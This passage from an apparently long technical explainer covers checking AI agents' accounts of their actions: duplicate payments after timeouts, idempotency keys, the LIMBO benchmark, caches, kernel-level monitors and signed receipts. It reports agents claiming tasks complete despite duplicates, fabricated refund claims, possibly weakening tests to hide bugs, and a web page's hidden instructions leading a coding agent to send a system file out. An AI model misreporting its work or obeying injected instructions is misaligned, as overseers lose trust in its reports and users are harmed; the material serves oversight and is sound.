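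Suppose the agent follows a policy of always completing a lost refund within five minutes of the timeout, and the list of refunds lags by one minute. If the original request is lost, the agent must send a second one within those five minutes. Now suppose the original is only delayed and will execute ten minutes after the timeout. For the first five minutes, the list looks the same as if the request had been lost, so the agent sends a second request in this case too. The original later executes as well, and the customer receives $80 in total.

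Even if the agent waits longer before resending, a long enough delay can still cause a duplicate. The agent could avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then a customer whose request was lost would get nothing. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can solve the problem by waiting until that time and the lag have both passed, then checking once. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

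By the second proposition, an agent can safely resend a request with the same idempotency key until it gets a confirmation, provided that the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome to any repeat. At most one copy takes effect because every copy, including any still in transit, has the same key, and at least one does because the agent keeps resending until it gets a confirmation. The proof also covers a request that the network delivers twice, and a half-finished batch if the service resumes it where it stopped.

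Real services don't always meet these conditions. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes two versions of its interface. In the first, Stripe saves the reply to the original request and returns it to every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. The key still prevents a second refund, but an agent waiting for a confirmation could keep getting the same error until the key expires. In the second version, a repeat completes unfinished work where possible and returns an updated reply.

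### How agents handled these failures in LIMBO

Li built a test called LIMBO to find out how agents cope with such failures. It simulates six services: billing, email, support tickets, social media, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent bills two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. A program injects a fault at one of the services, and a ledger records every effect that actually occurred. A grading program compares the ledger with the task's requirements, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

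The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models, three production agent frameworks and a minimal one. When a check could reveal whether a write (an action that changes something) had taken effect, the six strongest models duplicated only 0.5% of writes after a lost reply, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated 18%. After a misleading server error, the rates were 8% for the stronger models and 47% for the weaker ones.

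The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes with a late commit, and the rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It did not find the post in the account's list, so it published the text again and reported that the task was complete. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first request.

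The 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request didn't wait long enough, and all of them produced duplicates. Nearly all were using services whose search results or listings lagged by two or three minutes. They counted the lag from the time of the error, but the original request executed after the error, so it still didn't appear when they checked.

In LIMBO, the six models' duplicate rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice. The agent received an ordinary success response, so it had no reason to check. Only a key sent with the first request could have prevented the duplicate, and most of LIMBO's write operations don't accept one. The rate was almost the same for every model, so it mainly reflects the mix of services in the test.

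Agents can do worse with a misleading way to check than with no way to check. They duplicated the affected write in 13% of episodes when no list or search could show its effect, compared with 28% when a fully up-to-date list was available. Without a list, the strongest models usually asked a simulated operator for help. That operator always told the truth, so asking may look safer here than it would be at a busy company.

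Li also tested software that waits before it checks. When every late commit took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% exactly-once success, meaning the task was complete and no effect occurred too often. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait gave only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. Keys, with a small program to attach them, gave 94% in a minute and a half. Li chose these delays instead of measuring them at real services, so a shop can't use the percentages to decide how long to wait for its own processor.

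### What keys changed

In LIMBO's standard setting, only the billing service and one social media platform accept idempotency keys. Li reran four of the models with keys available on every write that could create a duplicate. The agents attached a key in 98% of the episodes with faults, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with keys on two services | Duplicates with keys on every such write |
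|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the write took effect | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the write took effect | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

These figures include one of the weaker models, so the rate after a lost reply is well above 0.5%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys incorrectly. Li found no duplicates in the 432 late commits where the agent reused the original key. In 56 others, the agent added a key only on the second attempt, and 68% of those attempts produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

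Final reports were almost useless for finding duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 main-test episodes with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Many of these were honest errors, because an agent whose request the network delivered twice had seen only one success. After a timeout, however, the agent had reason to doubt the outcome and could have told the user.

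Duplicates may be more common in ordinary use than these results suggest, because each LIMBO task ended with a request to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits.

### Moving the check into software

An operator can have software, rather than the model, check whether an earlier call took effect. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a wrapper that does this and runs each tool call for the agent. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper queries the service and repeats the call only if the effect is missing.

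In 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, the wrapper reduced duplicates. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in a task that recorded an invoice. But the agent without the wrapper was told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison therefore shows that checking is better than retrying blindly, but not that agents that already check need a wrapper.

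Li built a similar wrapper for LIMBO and found that it changed exactly-once success by at most three percentage points for each of four models. Three of the models already checked carefully, and the wrapper failed on late commits just as the models had. Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checked but never retried, and it did about as well as the full wrapper.

An agent can become less careful when it is told that software will check outcomes. Li tested a more elaborate program that told the model it would verify the outcome before any identical retry. With this program, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

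Wrappers also keep information out of the trace. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper resolves ambiguous results without notifying the model. If the framework records only the final result, the trace shows one successful call, while the gateway log shows a failed attempt, a query and a second attempt. Wrappers should log every step under the ID of the original tool call.

### Retries that the model never requested

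Many programs retry failed requests automatically, without first checking whether the original went through. Li simulated this by adding software that repeated a request up to three times after a timeout, server error or rate limit. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost reply led to a second write before the model received any sign of a problem, so even the most careful model had no chance to check.

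Such a retry appears differently in the records depending on which program made it. If the framework resends the call, the trace may contain one call and the gateway log two. If the gateway resends the call, its log may show one incoming request and two outgoing ones, or only the incoming one. If the refund server resends the request, only its log and the processor's record of incoming requests can show the second request.

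Automatic retries are much safer with keys. Stripe's software libraries can generate a key and reuse it when they retry, but that key normally covers only one call to the library. If the framework stops waiting and the agent calls the refund tool again, the refund server calls the library a second time. The library then generates a new key, and the processor treats the second $40 refund as a separate request.

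Stripe therefore advises developers to create and store a key for each operation if their software may retry it across separate library calls. The shop should create the key when it starts the refund and send it with every attempt. The order number alone would be a poor key because, if the customer later returned the pan and was due another $40, the processor would return the saved reply for the teapot refund and not issue the second one.

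Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent, the action, its content and a time period. Including the time period lets the agent repeat an action on another day. But a retry just after the period ends would have a different key from the original attempt, and two separate but identical actions within one period would share a key.

### Keys that expire, change or have no effect

A service has to remember a key to recognise it, and services keep keys for different lengths of time:

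- Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface and uses a 30-day window in the second.
- The documentation of Lead Bank, a US bank, gives 48 hours, after which a customer can use the same key for another request.
- Plane, a payroll company, reserves the right to expire keys after 30 days.

Suppose a refund times out on Friday evening and someone in finance resends it on Monday morning with the original key. Under the 24-hour rule, the processor may have deleted the key by then, in which case it would process the request as new. If the first refund also went through, the ledger now has two refunds from requests with the same key, even though the processor followed the rule.

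Stripe advises developers not to retry a request after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. Instead, they should look up the refund, inspect the original request in Stripe's dashboard and check the notifications Stripe has sent. If they still can't tell whether the refund went through, they should contact Stripe support before trying again. The finance team's noon deadline for resolving the teapot refund falls within the 24 hours, so a safe retry is still possible then.

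The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is still working on a common format for these keys. The current draft, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), is dated 22 October. A service that follows it must publish its rules for keys, including any expiry. Many of the services the draft lists use other names for the header or put the key in the request body.

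The draft recommends different replies to a repeated key, which can help the shop find out what happened to the original request:

- If the original is complete, the service returns a reply consistent with that outcome.
- If the original is still running, the service returns error 409. The request has arrived, and a late commit is possible.
- If the content has changed, the service returns error 422. It has seen the key before, but with a different request.

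Agents pose a particular risk of changing a request when they retry it, because the model may reword an email or a refund note. The shop's software should store the original request and resend it exactly. Stripe also warns against retrying with a new key after a 409 error, because that can start a second operation.

When Stripe returns a saved reply, it adds the header "Idempotent-Replayed: true". The shop's gateway log doesn't contain this header unless the refund server passes it on, so the refund server should record it. Two attempts, one refund and a replay header are together strong evidence of a harmless retry.

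A key in the trace doesn't prove that the service used it. Jena and colleagues caution that a client can't assume a service will honour a key without knowing that service's rules. In LIMBO, the tool for publishing posts has a field for a key on all four social media platforms, but three of the platforms ignore it.

Models can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out request, its original key and an explanation of how the service handled keys. Some prompts also included a second key that offered no protection. When the second key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 10 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna did so in 39 of 40. Most of the failures under the first label left the request unresolved, but in 11 decisions Luna used the wrong key.

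This result is narrow. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, chose correctly in every such test. All the tests used four invented software tasks with one decision each, with the models' reasoning turned off. The phrase "recovery key" may have sounded like a recommendation, though new phrasings gave a similar gap for Luna, 27 of 120 against 113 of 120. An agent could see an unrelated key in an old tool result, so it is better for an operator to have software attach the stored key than to let the model choose one.

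Liu and colleagues also give a rule for judging a retry afterwards. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result doesn't prove either point. Under this rule, an investigator can class a retry as a mistake even if the customer happened to receive only one refund.

### Replies from a cache

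A cache stores a reply so that a program can reuse it for a later request. When the cache answers an agent's request, the agent receives a real result, but the request never reaches the service, so the service doesn't record it.

Suppose the agent looks up order 1041 twice within ten minutes. If the framework caches the first result and reuses it, the second call appears in the trace but not in the gateway log. An investigator who checks only the second call against the gateway log could conclude that the agent invented the call.

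When the gateway or another proxy caches replies, the gateway log may show both lookups while the order system shows only the first. Some gateways log a cached reply as a "cache hit", but others log it like any other success. Ordinary web proxies rarely cache replies to MCP tool calls, because clients send these calls as POST requests, which caches normally forward to the server. If a gateway does cache them, it is usually because the operator turned that feature on.

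A content delivery network keeps copies of a website's pages on servers close to the site's visitors. If the agent checks a parcel on a delivery company's website, the reply may come from one of these copies. Both the trace and the shop's proxy log then show a complete exchange, but the delivery company's server has no record of the request. The network's log might contain the request, but the shop would need the delivery company's help to get that log.

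The shop can check whether a reply came from a cache by looking for an earlier request with the same arguments that reached the service. That request should fall within the cache's storage time and have an identical result, including any timestamps the service added. Web caches also add an "Age" header, which shows roughly how many seconds ago the service produced or last confirmed the reply. If the shop finds no earlier request and no sign of a cached reply, caching probably doesn't explain the missing entry.

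Caches should only supply replies to reads, so a refund that appears in the trace but not in the gateway log needs another explanation. It may come from a replay, in which a framework restarts an agent after a failure and reuses the results of its earlier calls. Li describes AgentRewind, a system that can't undo calls to outside services and so replays them from its own log. After such a restart, a trace could show the same refund twice, with the same refund ID, while the gateway log and the ledger show it once.

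Caching can also lead the agent to issue a second refund if it checks for an existing one and gets a copy of the list stored before the first refund. Any check after a timeout should bypass the cache. If the agent reads a customer's details from a stored copy, the customer database has no entry for that read, so the shop also needs the cache's log to know what the agent saw.

### The pattern each cause leaves

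The table applies to the shop's refund agent and assumes that both logs are complete. Until the refund appears, the shop can't tell a lost request from a late commit with a single query. Stripe's *Error handling* recommends retrying with the same key and content after a connection failure, but reconciling before retrying if a server error leaves the outcome unknown.

| Cause | Trace | Gateway log | Service's ledger or access log | Next check |
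|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | Timeout | Request without a reply, or nothing | No refund | Resend with the same key while it is valid; without a key, ask the processor |
| Reply lost | Timeout | Success, or no reply | One refund | Search the ledger for the tool call ID, and don't resend |
| Late commit | Timeout | No reply, or a success after the timeout | No refund at first, one later | Query again after any documented maximum delay, and compare the refund's creation time with the timeout |
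| Retry with the same valid key | One or two calls | One or two requests | One refund | Look for the key and a replay header in the refund server's log |
| Retry with a new, missing or expired key | One or two calls | One or two requests | Two refunds | Compare the keys and times of both attempts |
| Request delivered twice | One successful call | One successful request | Two refunds | Check whether the refund server sent one request or two |
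| Framework cache | Call and result | Nothing | No request | Find the earlier call that produced the result |
| Gateway or proxy cache | Call and result | Call and result, perhaps marked as a cache hit | No request | Check the cache settings and find the earlier request |
| Content delivery network | Call and result | Call and result | No request | Check the "Age" header, or ask the service for the network's log |
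| Replay after a restart | Two calls with the same refund ID | One request | One refund | Look for a restart between the two calls |
| Fabricated refund | Usually no call, only a claim in the final report | Nothing | No refund, even after a long wait | Check for other routes to the processor and for refunds under other credentials |

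## Matching an agent's account to low-level system events

A payment processor's ledger can show whether a refund took place, but much of what agents do leaves no record with another organisation. Suppose the kitchenware shop also has a coding agent that maintains its website, and the agent reports, "I read the config, edited the refund handler and ran the tests." If the report is true, all of this happened on the shop's own computer, so the best outside record is a log of operating-system events, such as programs starting, files opening and connections forming.

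Running the tests is one step in the agent's report, but it may produce hundreds of entries in the log of events from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A shell starts Python, Python loads its libraries from many files, and the test program opens the test files, connects to a local database, writes its results and exits. The events contain program paths, arguments, file names, network addresses and the number of the process (a running program) involved. The kernel has no category for tests, so anyone checking the report has to work out which events belong to which claim.

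*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) explains that a command in an agent's trace doesn't prove that the corresponding process ran, and that a process in the system log doesn't show which agent or tool call it was working for. Timestamps alone can't identify the agent or tool call when several agents are active at once.

### How AgentSight links events to the model's output

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that records both an agent's exchanges with its model and its low-level system events, without changing the agent's code. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator attach small, safety-checked programs to chosen points in the kernel and in other software. Some of these probes attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, where they copy the model's prompts and responses as plain text.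 Others log program starts and selected system calls, which are requests to the kernel, such as to open a file. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes unrelated to the agent.

The copied responses include the final report, so the shop gets an independent record of what the model wrote, without relying on the agent framework. However, the agent must not have administrator rights, or it could remove the probes.

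AgentSight links a model's response to later events by three signals:

- **Process lineage:** AgentSight builds a family tree of processes by recording which process started which. If the agent runs a script and the script starts a compiler, the compiler still counts as the agent's.
- **Closeness in time:** An event that follows a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds may be its result.
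- **Matching arguments:** A command, file name or web address from the response may reappear in a system call.

Suppose the model outputs the command `pytest tests/`, which runs Python tests. If a descendant of the agent's process starts pytest with the same argument 200 milliseconds later, all three signals agree. The evidence is weaker for the files that pytest then opens. Most of their names don't appear in the model's output, and pytest may open them after the time window has closed, so only lineage connects them to the command.

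Once AgentSight has linked the events, it passes them to a second language model, which assesses whether they fit the agent's goal. Zheng and colleagues tried this in three case studies. In one, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The third followed six coding agents working together and produced 3,153 events even after merging. It showed agents waiting for each other because they needed the same locked files.

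Zheng and colleagues also timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The monitor added 3.4% to the time for exploring a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough because an agent may take different steps on each run, and the 4.9% increase was about one second.

The case studies don't measure how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong response or misses a link. Zheng and colleagues write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", which is too strong. If two subagents run the same command within half a second, the lineage, time and arguments could match either subagent. An operator who wanted to use such links as evidence against an agent would first need to test the method on runs where the correct links are known.

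### Effects that appear after the agent has finished

Lineage and closeness in time both fail to link an event to an agent's action when the action takes effect later through another program. For example, the coding agent might write a script and schedule it for the next hour. The operating system's scheduler then starts the script, so the new process isn't a descendant of the agent and begins long after the model's response.

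*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling processes and files with numbers. When the model receives a new prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a number to that exchange and to the process behind it. Child processes inherit the number. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the number too, and so does any process that later opens it. The scheduled script would therefore carry the number of the exchange in which the agent wrote it. Network connections can pass the number on in the same way.

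In both of Bao and colleagues' case studies, AgentLoupe traced a delayed effect to its source. In one of them, the effect carried over from one agent session into another. Across three tasks, with five runs each, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time. AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% on the same machine.

Labels can also spread too far. If the coding agent adds a line to a shared log file, every program that later opens the file could appear to be acting on the agent's behalf. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new number at each independent prompt and recording only a cross-reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many links are false or missing.

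*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design that marks the agent's process without reading the model's traffic. The mark spreads to child processes, to files they write and to processes that read those files. When a marked child process ends, its parent also gets the mark, even if the parent never used the child's output. Cui and colleagues chose this rule because they preferred some false links to losing track of short-lived helpers. The mark can show that a file has some connection to the agent, but not which prompt led to the file.

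Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs of one prepared scenario, with two versions of the software on two kinds of computer. This shows the rules work consistently, but a single scenario provides little evidence of how many false links they would produce in ordinary use. Agent-Warden increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5% in a synthetic test. It doesn't cover programs that access files through memory mapping, a method that bypasses ordinary read and write calls. File marks also disappear when the computer restarts, and sometimes earlier if it runs short of memory.

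### When to leave an event unlinked

ExecWeave, Wong and Chen's own system, links commands to processes more cautiously. For each command in the agent's trace, it looks for compatible processes that started within a set time, three seconds by default. It adds a link, labeled as inferred, only if exactly one process fits, because a wrong link could attribute one agent's actions to another.

This rule can still go wrong if the monitor missed the real process. Suppose two subagents each report running pytest, but the log contains only one pytest process. If that process falls within the time limit for the wrong subagent's command, ExecWeave links it to that command because it is the only candidate. Wong and Chen call this "false uniqueness" and reproduced it with artificial event logs. A simpler rule that compared only program paths did just as well on those logs, so they don't claim that their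 full matching method is more accurate.

Missed processes are a real possibility because ExecWeave's standard monitor takes snapshots at intervals instead of logging each program start. Wong and Chen measured how often it caught a short-lived process, with 30 attempts for each combination:

| How long the process lasted | Time between snapshots | Times detected |
|---|---|---|
| About 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
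| About 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| About 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| About 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| About 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

A log built from snapshots would almost certainly show a test run that lasts several seconds, but it might miss a quick status check. Taking the snapshots also raised median running time by 62% to 409% on three workloads that used many files and child processes. AgentSight's probes log each program start as it happens, so they don't miss a program just because it ran briefly, though any monitor can lose entries if events arrive faster than it can store them.

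The shop should find out how its monitor collects events before treating a process missing from the log as evidence against an agent. It can also run a few harmless commands of known duration and count how many appear in the log.

### The Agent Execution Record and its fidelity score

An operator can avoid much of this reconstruction by comparing tool calls and typed commands instead of kernel events. In March 2026, Vispute and Kadam of Oracle proposed a format for this, the Agent Execution Record. As it works, the agent records its reason for each step, its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, its conclusions, and what it plans to do next.

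After the session, a program called the reconciler compares these steps with logs of MCP calls, shell commands and file changes kept by three independent interceptors. It checks coverage (whether each entry has a counterpart), then tool names, then inputs.

The search that an agent reported for Montreal but sent for Ashburn passes the first two checks and fails only the third. The mismatch proves that the agent's account is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong region or chose the right one and misreported it.

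The interceptors also miss some events. The file watcher doesn't detect when a program only reads a file, so the shop could confirm an agent's claim that "I read the config" only if the agent read it with an MCP tool or a shell command. The command monitor works inside the bash shell, so it doesn't record programs that a Python script starts directly. An operator could fill both gaps with the kernel events that AgentSight collects.

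The reconciler summarises its results in the fidelity score. The reconciler itself writes the score into the record, so that the agent can't grade its own work. The score has five parts: coverage of MCP calls, coverage of shell commands, the rate of matching tool names, the fabrication rate and the rate of hidden calls. Suppose the agent lists ten calls, the interceptors logged twelve, and nine match. One natural way to calculate the last two rates would give 10% for fabrication (one of the ten listed calls has no match) and 25% for hidden calls (three of the twelve logged calls have no match).

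Vispute and Kadam give no formula for combining the parts, so two teams could calculate different scores from the same logs. The list also has no separate rate for matching inputs. Unless the tool-name rate also covers inputs, the run with the Montreal error could receive a perfect score.

Nobody yet knows what a normal fidelity score is. Vispute and Kadam describe empirical validation as ongoing work and report no score from any run. Their only results are preliminary storage estimates for an idealised ten-step investigation. They plan to publish the average score, the kinds of mismatch and how the score relates to an investigation's complexity. Until then, an operator would learn more from the list of mismatches than from the score.

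### Aligning a report with a list of events

Record linkage, the field-by-field scoring used for gateway entries, compares entries in pairs and doesn't consider the order of a whole run. Order matters for a coding agent because tests that ran before an edit don't show that the edited code works. Process mining, which studies how organisations work by analysing event logs, uses a method called alignment to compare whole sequences. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignment as the state of the art for checking recorded behaviour against a model of the expected process.

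*Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) defines an alignment. An alignment places two sequences in two rows without changing the order of either. Each column contains a step from each row, or a step from one row and a gap in the other. In the standard version, a matching pair has a penalty of 0, a step beside a gap has a penalty of 1, and two different steps can't share a column. The best alignment has the lowest total penalty, and its unpaired steps are the exceptions.

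Before aligning the low-level events with the agent's report, the shop has to turn them into similar steps. *Unsupervised Event Abstraction using Pattern Abstraction and Local Process Models* (2017) describes one approach. Each high-level activity has a pattern of low-level events, and a program searches the log for exact or approximate matches. For "run tests", the pattern might be the start of a test program, the opening of test files and an exit. The shop should require the program start in every match, because otherwise a text search that opens the same files could count as an approximate test run.

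Suppose the monitor logged these events for the coding agent:

| Time | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The agent's process opens the config file for reading | Read config |
| 10:02:20 | The agent's process writes to the refund handler | Edit handler |
| 10:02:21 | A shell starts grep, a text-search program, on the test folder | Search tests |
| 10:02:21 | The grep process opens a test file for reading | Search tests |
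| 10:02:21 | The grep process exits successfully | Search tests |

The best alignment pairs the reading and the editing, and leaves one step unpaired on each side:

| Agent's report | Read config | Edit handler | Run tests | (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System events | Read config | Edit handler | (gap) | Search tests |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A program can find this result without trying every arrangement. Let cost(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of the report with the first j steps in the log. If one of the two sequences is empty, the cost is the length of the other. Otherwise:

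cost(i, j) = the smallest of cost(i − 1, j) + 1, cost(i, j − 1) + 1 and, if steps i and j match, cost(i − 1, j − 1)

The first two steps match on both sides, so cost(2, 2) is 0. Adding one more step to either side gives cost(3, 2) = cost(2, 3) = 1. The last steps don't match, so cost(3, 3) = 1 + 1 = 2.

Dividing the total by what it would be if every step were left unpaired, then subtracting the result from 1, gives a fitness value between 0 and 1. As with the fidelity score, the exceptions are more informative than the total. Here the fitness value is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, although the most important claim in the report has no support. In an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, a process model scored 0.8 even though only 455 of 1,391 cases fitted it completely.

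The costs don't all have to be 1. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest a higher cost for skipping a payment than for skipping a minor check, and a cost of 0.8 for pairing two similar activities. The shop should be careful with these lower pairing costs. If pairing "run tests" with "search tests" cost 0.8, the best alignment would put them in the same column, because 0.8 is less than 2, and a false claim would look like a slight difference in wording.

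Reports usually leave out most of what an agent did, so the log will contain many unpaired steps that don't matter. The shop could set a low penalty for unreported searches and file reads, and a high one for unreported deletions and messages to outside services. A claim with no matching step in the log should always get a high penalty.

Several alignments can have the same lowest cost. Suppose the agent reports editing the handler and then running the tests, but the log shows the tests first. The program can pair the edits and leave the tests unpaired, or do the reverse, and both cost 2. The unpaired action can look fabricated, but the agent did both and simply ran the tests on the old code. When the same step is unpaired in both rows, a reviewer should check for a change of order before calling anything fabricated.

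If the agent says it ran tests but the log shows no matching process, a similar check is needed. The monitor may have missed the process, or the tests may have run inside a Python program that was already open, in which case the log would show the test files opening but no new process. If neither happened, the claim that tests ran on this computer is false. A pytest process in the log would support the claim that the agent ran the tests, but not that they passed. Checking whether they passed requires the exit status, since pytest returns 0 when the tests it ran passed, 1 when some failed and 5 when it found no tests to run.

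### Questions that system events can't answer

Some events could belong to more than one step. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which some types of low-level event could occur during any of three hospital activities. A coding agent's log has the same problem. If an agent opens a config file once, then edits a handler and runs the tests, it may have needed the file for either task or for both. Two subagents working inside one process are even harder to separate, because every event carries the same process number. The agent framework can help by putting the tool call ID into an environment variable, which child processes normally inherit. Without such an identifier, whoever reconciles the records should list every step the event could belong to, without choosing one.

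These events also don't record the agent's intention. Suppose the coding agent changes a test file, runs pytest again and gets a pass. It may have corrected a faulty test or weakened a good one to hide a bug, and the kernel would log the same events in both cases. The contents of the change would help a reviewer judge its effect, but the only evidence of the agent's reason would still be the model's own text. Vispute and Kadam propose a more limited check of whether an agent that says it wants to rule out a certain fault then runs a command that could do so. Failing this check would show that the stated reason doesn't fit the action, but passing it wouldn't prove that the reason was genuine.

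Local monitoring also covers only the computer it runs on. Many software teams run their tests on a separate build server, so an agent might truthfully report running tests when the shop's log shows no test process, only a connection to that server. A probe like AgentSight's might recover the request and the reply, if the program uses an encryption library that the probe covers. Confirming whether the tests ran, and on which version of the code, would require the build server's own records.

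## Confirmations and signed receipts from the services an agent calls

To find out what happened on a build server or inside a payment processor, the shop needs evidence from the companies that run them. Auditors checking a client's bank balance similarly ask the bank, following rules that make it harder for the client to fake the answer. Some developers of agent software want to replace such requests with receipts that a program signs for every call. In most of their systems, however, the agent's operator controls the signing program.

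### How auditors confirm a balance

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 505* (2018) defines an external confirmation as a written reply that a third party sends directly to the auditor. A phone call from a bank, for example, doesn't count, but the auditor can ask the bank to reply in writing. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) has similar rules for audits of US public companies.

A positive request asks the bank to reply in every case, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the bank disagrees with the figure in the letter. Silence after a negative request is weak evidence because the bank may have agreed, ignored the letter or never received it. IAASA lets auditors use negative requests as their only direct test of a figure if four conditions hold:

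- the risk of error is low, and the auditor has evidence that the client's controls work
- the items are numerous, small and similar
- the auditor expects very few disagreements
- the auditor knows of no reason why recipients would ignore the letter

PCAOB doesn't accept negative requests alone under any conditions.

A clerk may also agree with the stated balance without looking it up. To prevent this, the auditor can leave the amount blank and ask the bank to fill it in. Blank forms give better evidence but may get fewer replies because they take more work to answer.

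If the bank doesn't reply to a positive request, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence. For an unpaid invoice, that evidence might be the customer's later payment or a carrier's shipping documents. If the auditor decides that only a reply would be sufficient, then under the Irish standard the auditor can't substitute other evidence and must consider what the missing reply means for the audit opinion.

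The US standard also lets an auditor check cash by directly accessing the bank's own information. The shop uses much the same method when it queries its processor's ledger. In May, the American Institute of CPAs approved a new standard with guidance on direct access, according to Bramwell's *AICPA’s Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*. The international standard is also under revision, with a public consultation planned for February 2027 (IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026)).

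### The false address at Peregrine

In July 2012, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, sued Peregrine Financial Group (also known as PFGBest), a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa, and its owner, Russell Wasendorf, for fraud (CFTC, 2012). The complaint alleged that Peregrine had claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money when it held about $5.1 million (Legal Newsline, *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*).

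Peregrine's auditor mailed a request to confirm the firm's bank balance, using a form and envelope that the firm's accounting staff had given her. In its order against her, the CFTC (2013) found that the request went to a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature on the form and confirmed the false balance. The CFTC permanently barred the auditor from practising before it.

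According to a separate complaint by the CFTC (2013), Wasendorf had rented the box to intercept mail meant for the bank, including letters from the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that supervised Peregrine. He also doctored the bank statements and replaced the bank's return address with the box's, according to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication. Anyone who checked the envelope against one of these statements would have found matching addresses.

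Peregrine's auditor sent the confirmation request herself, but the address came from Peregrine. Checking whether the reply came from a different address, which is a warning sign in the current US standard, would not have helped because the request itself had the false address. The auditor needed to get the bank's address from a source that Wasendorf couldn't influence. The US and Irish standards now both require auditors to determine that requests are properly addressed, and under the Irish standard this includes testing some or all of the addresses before sending.

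The fraud ended when the NFA switched to electronic confirmation. Wasendorf resisted for months and gave in on 8 July 2012. Within 24 hours, the NFA learned that the account had held about $6 million at the end of 2011, while the doctored statement showed about $220 million. These details come from slides by Fox (2012) for Confirmation.com, which sold the confirmation service and had an interest in telling the story. An electronic service is safe only if the client can't interfere with it. The PCAOB prohibits auditors from using an intermediary if the client could override its controls.

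An agent's configuration can mislead a checker in the same way as the envelope. Payment processors commonly offer a test environment, where a refund request gets a realistic reply but no money moves. If someone leaves the refund server connected to the test environment, every refund will appear to succeed, and a status query through the same server will seem to confirm it. An attacker could get the same result by replacing the processor's address with that of a fake service. The person reconciling the records should therefore take the address from the processor's documentation and log in to the live account with a separate, read-only credential.

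### Who holds the signing key

A signed receipt removes the need to send a request, but whoever holds the signing key still controls what it records. Keita and Homan (2026) make this point about scientific results in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*: researchers who hold the key that certifies their own experiments can certify any numbers they like. Most of the agent receipt systems that Figuera surveys leave the key on the operator's side.

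| Who holds the key | Example | Who could sign a false receipt | What the receipt can help check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | A faulty or compromised agent | Whether someone later changed the agent's account |
| The agent framework | NabaOS | The operator | The model's final report |
| The operator's proxy | Pipelock | The operator | The trace |
| The service that receives the call | Sello | The service | The agent and its operator |

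Anyone who steals a key can also sign false receipts. A service's key has another advantage over a proxy's key because the service has direct information about what it did with the request.

Figuera, who designed Sello, writes that no other system in the survey has the receiving service sign. But the survey also describes Signet, in which MCP servers sign their replies with their own keys, so Sello may not be the only one. A signature from an MCP server isn't always independent. The kitchenware shop runs its own refund server, so a receipt from that server would still come from the shop itself.

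### Receipts that the framework signs

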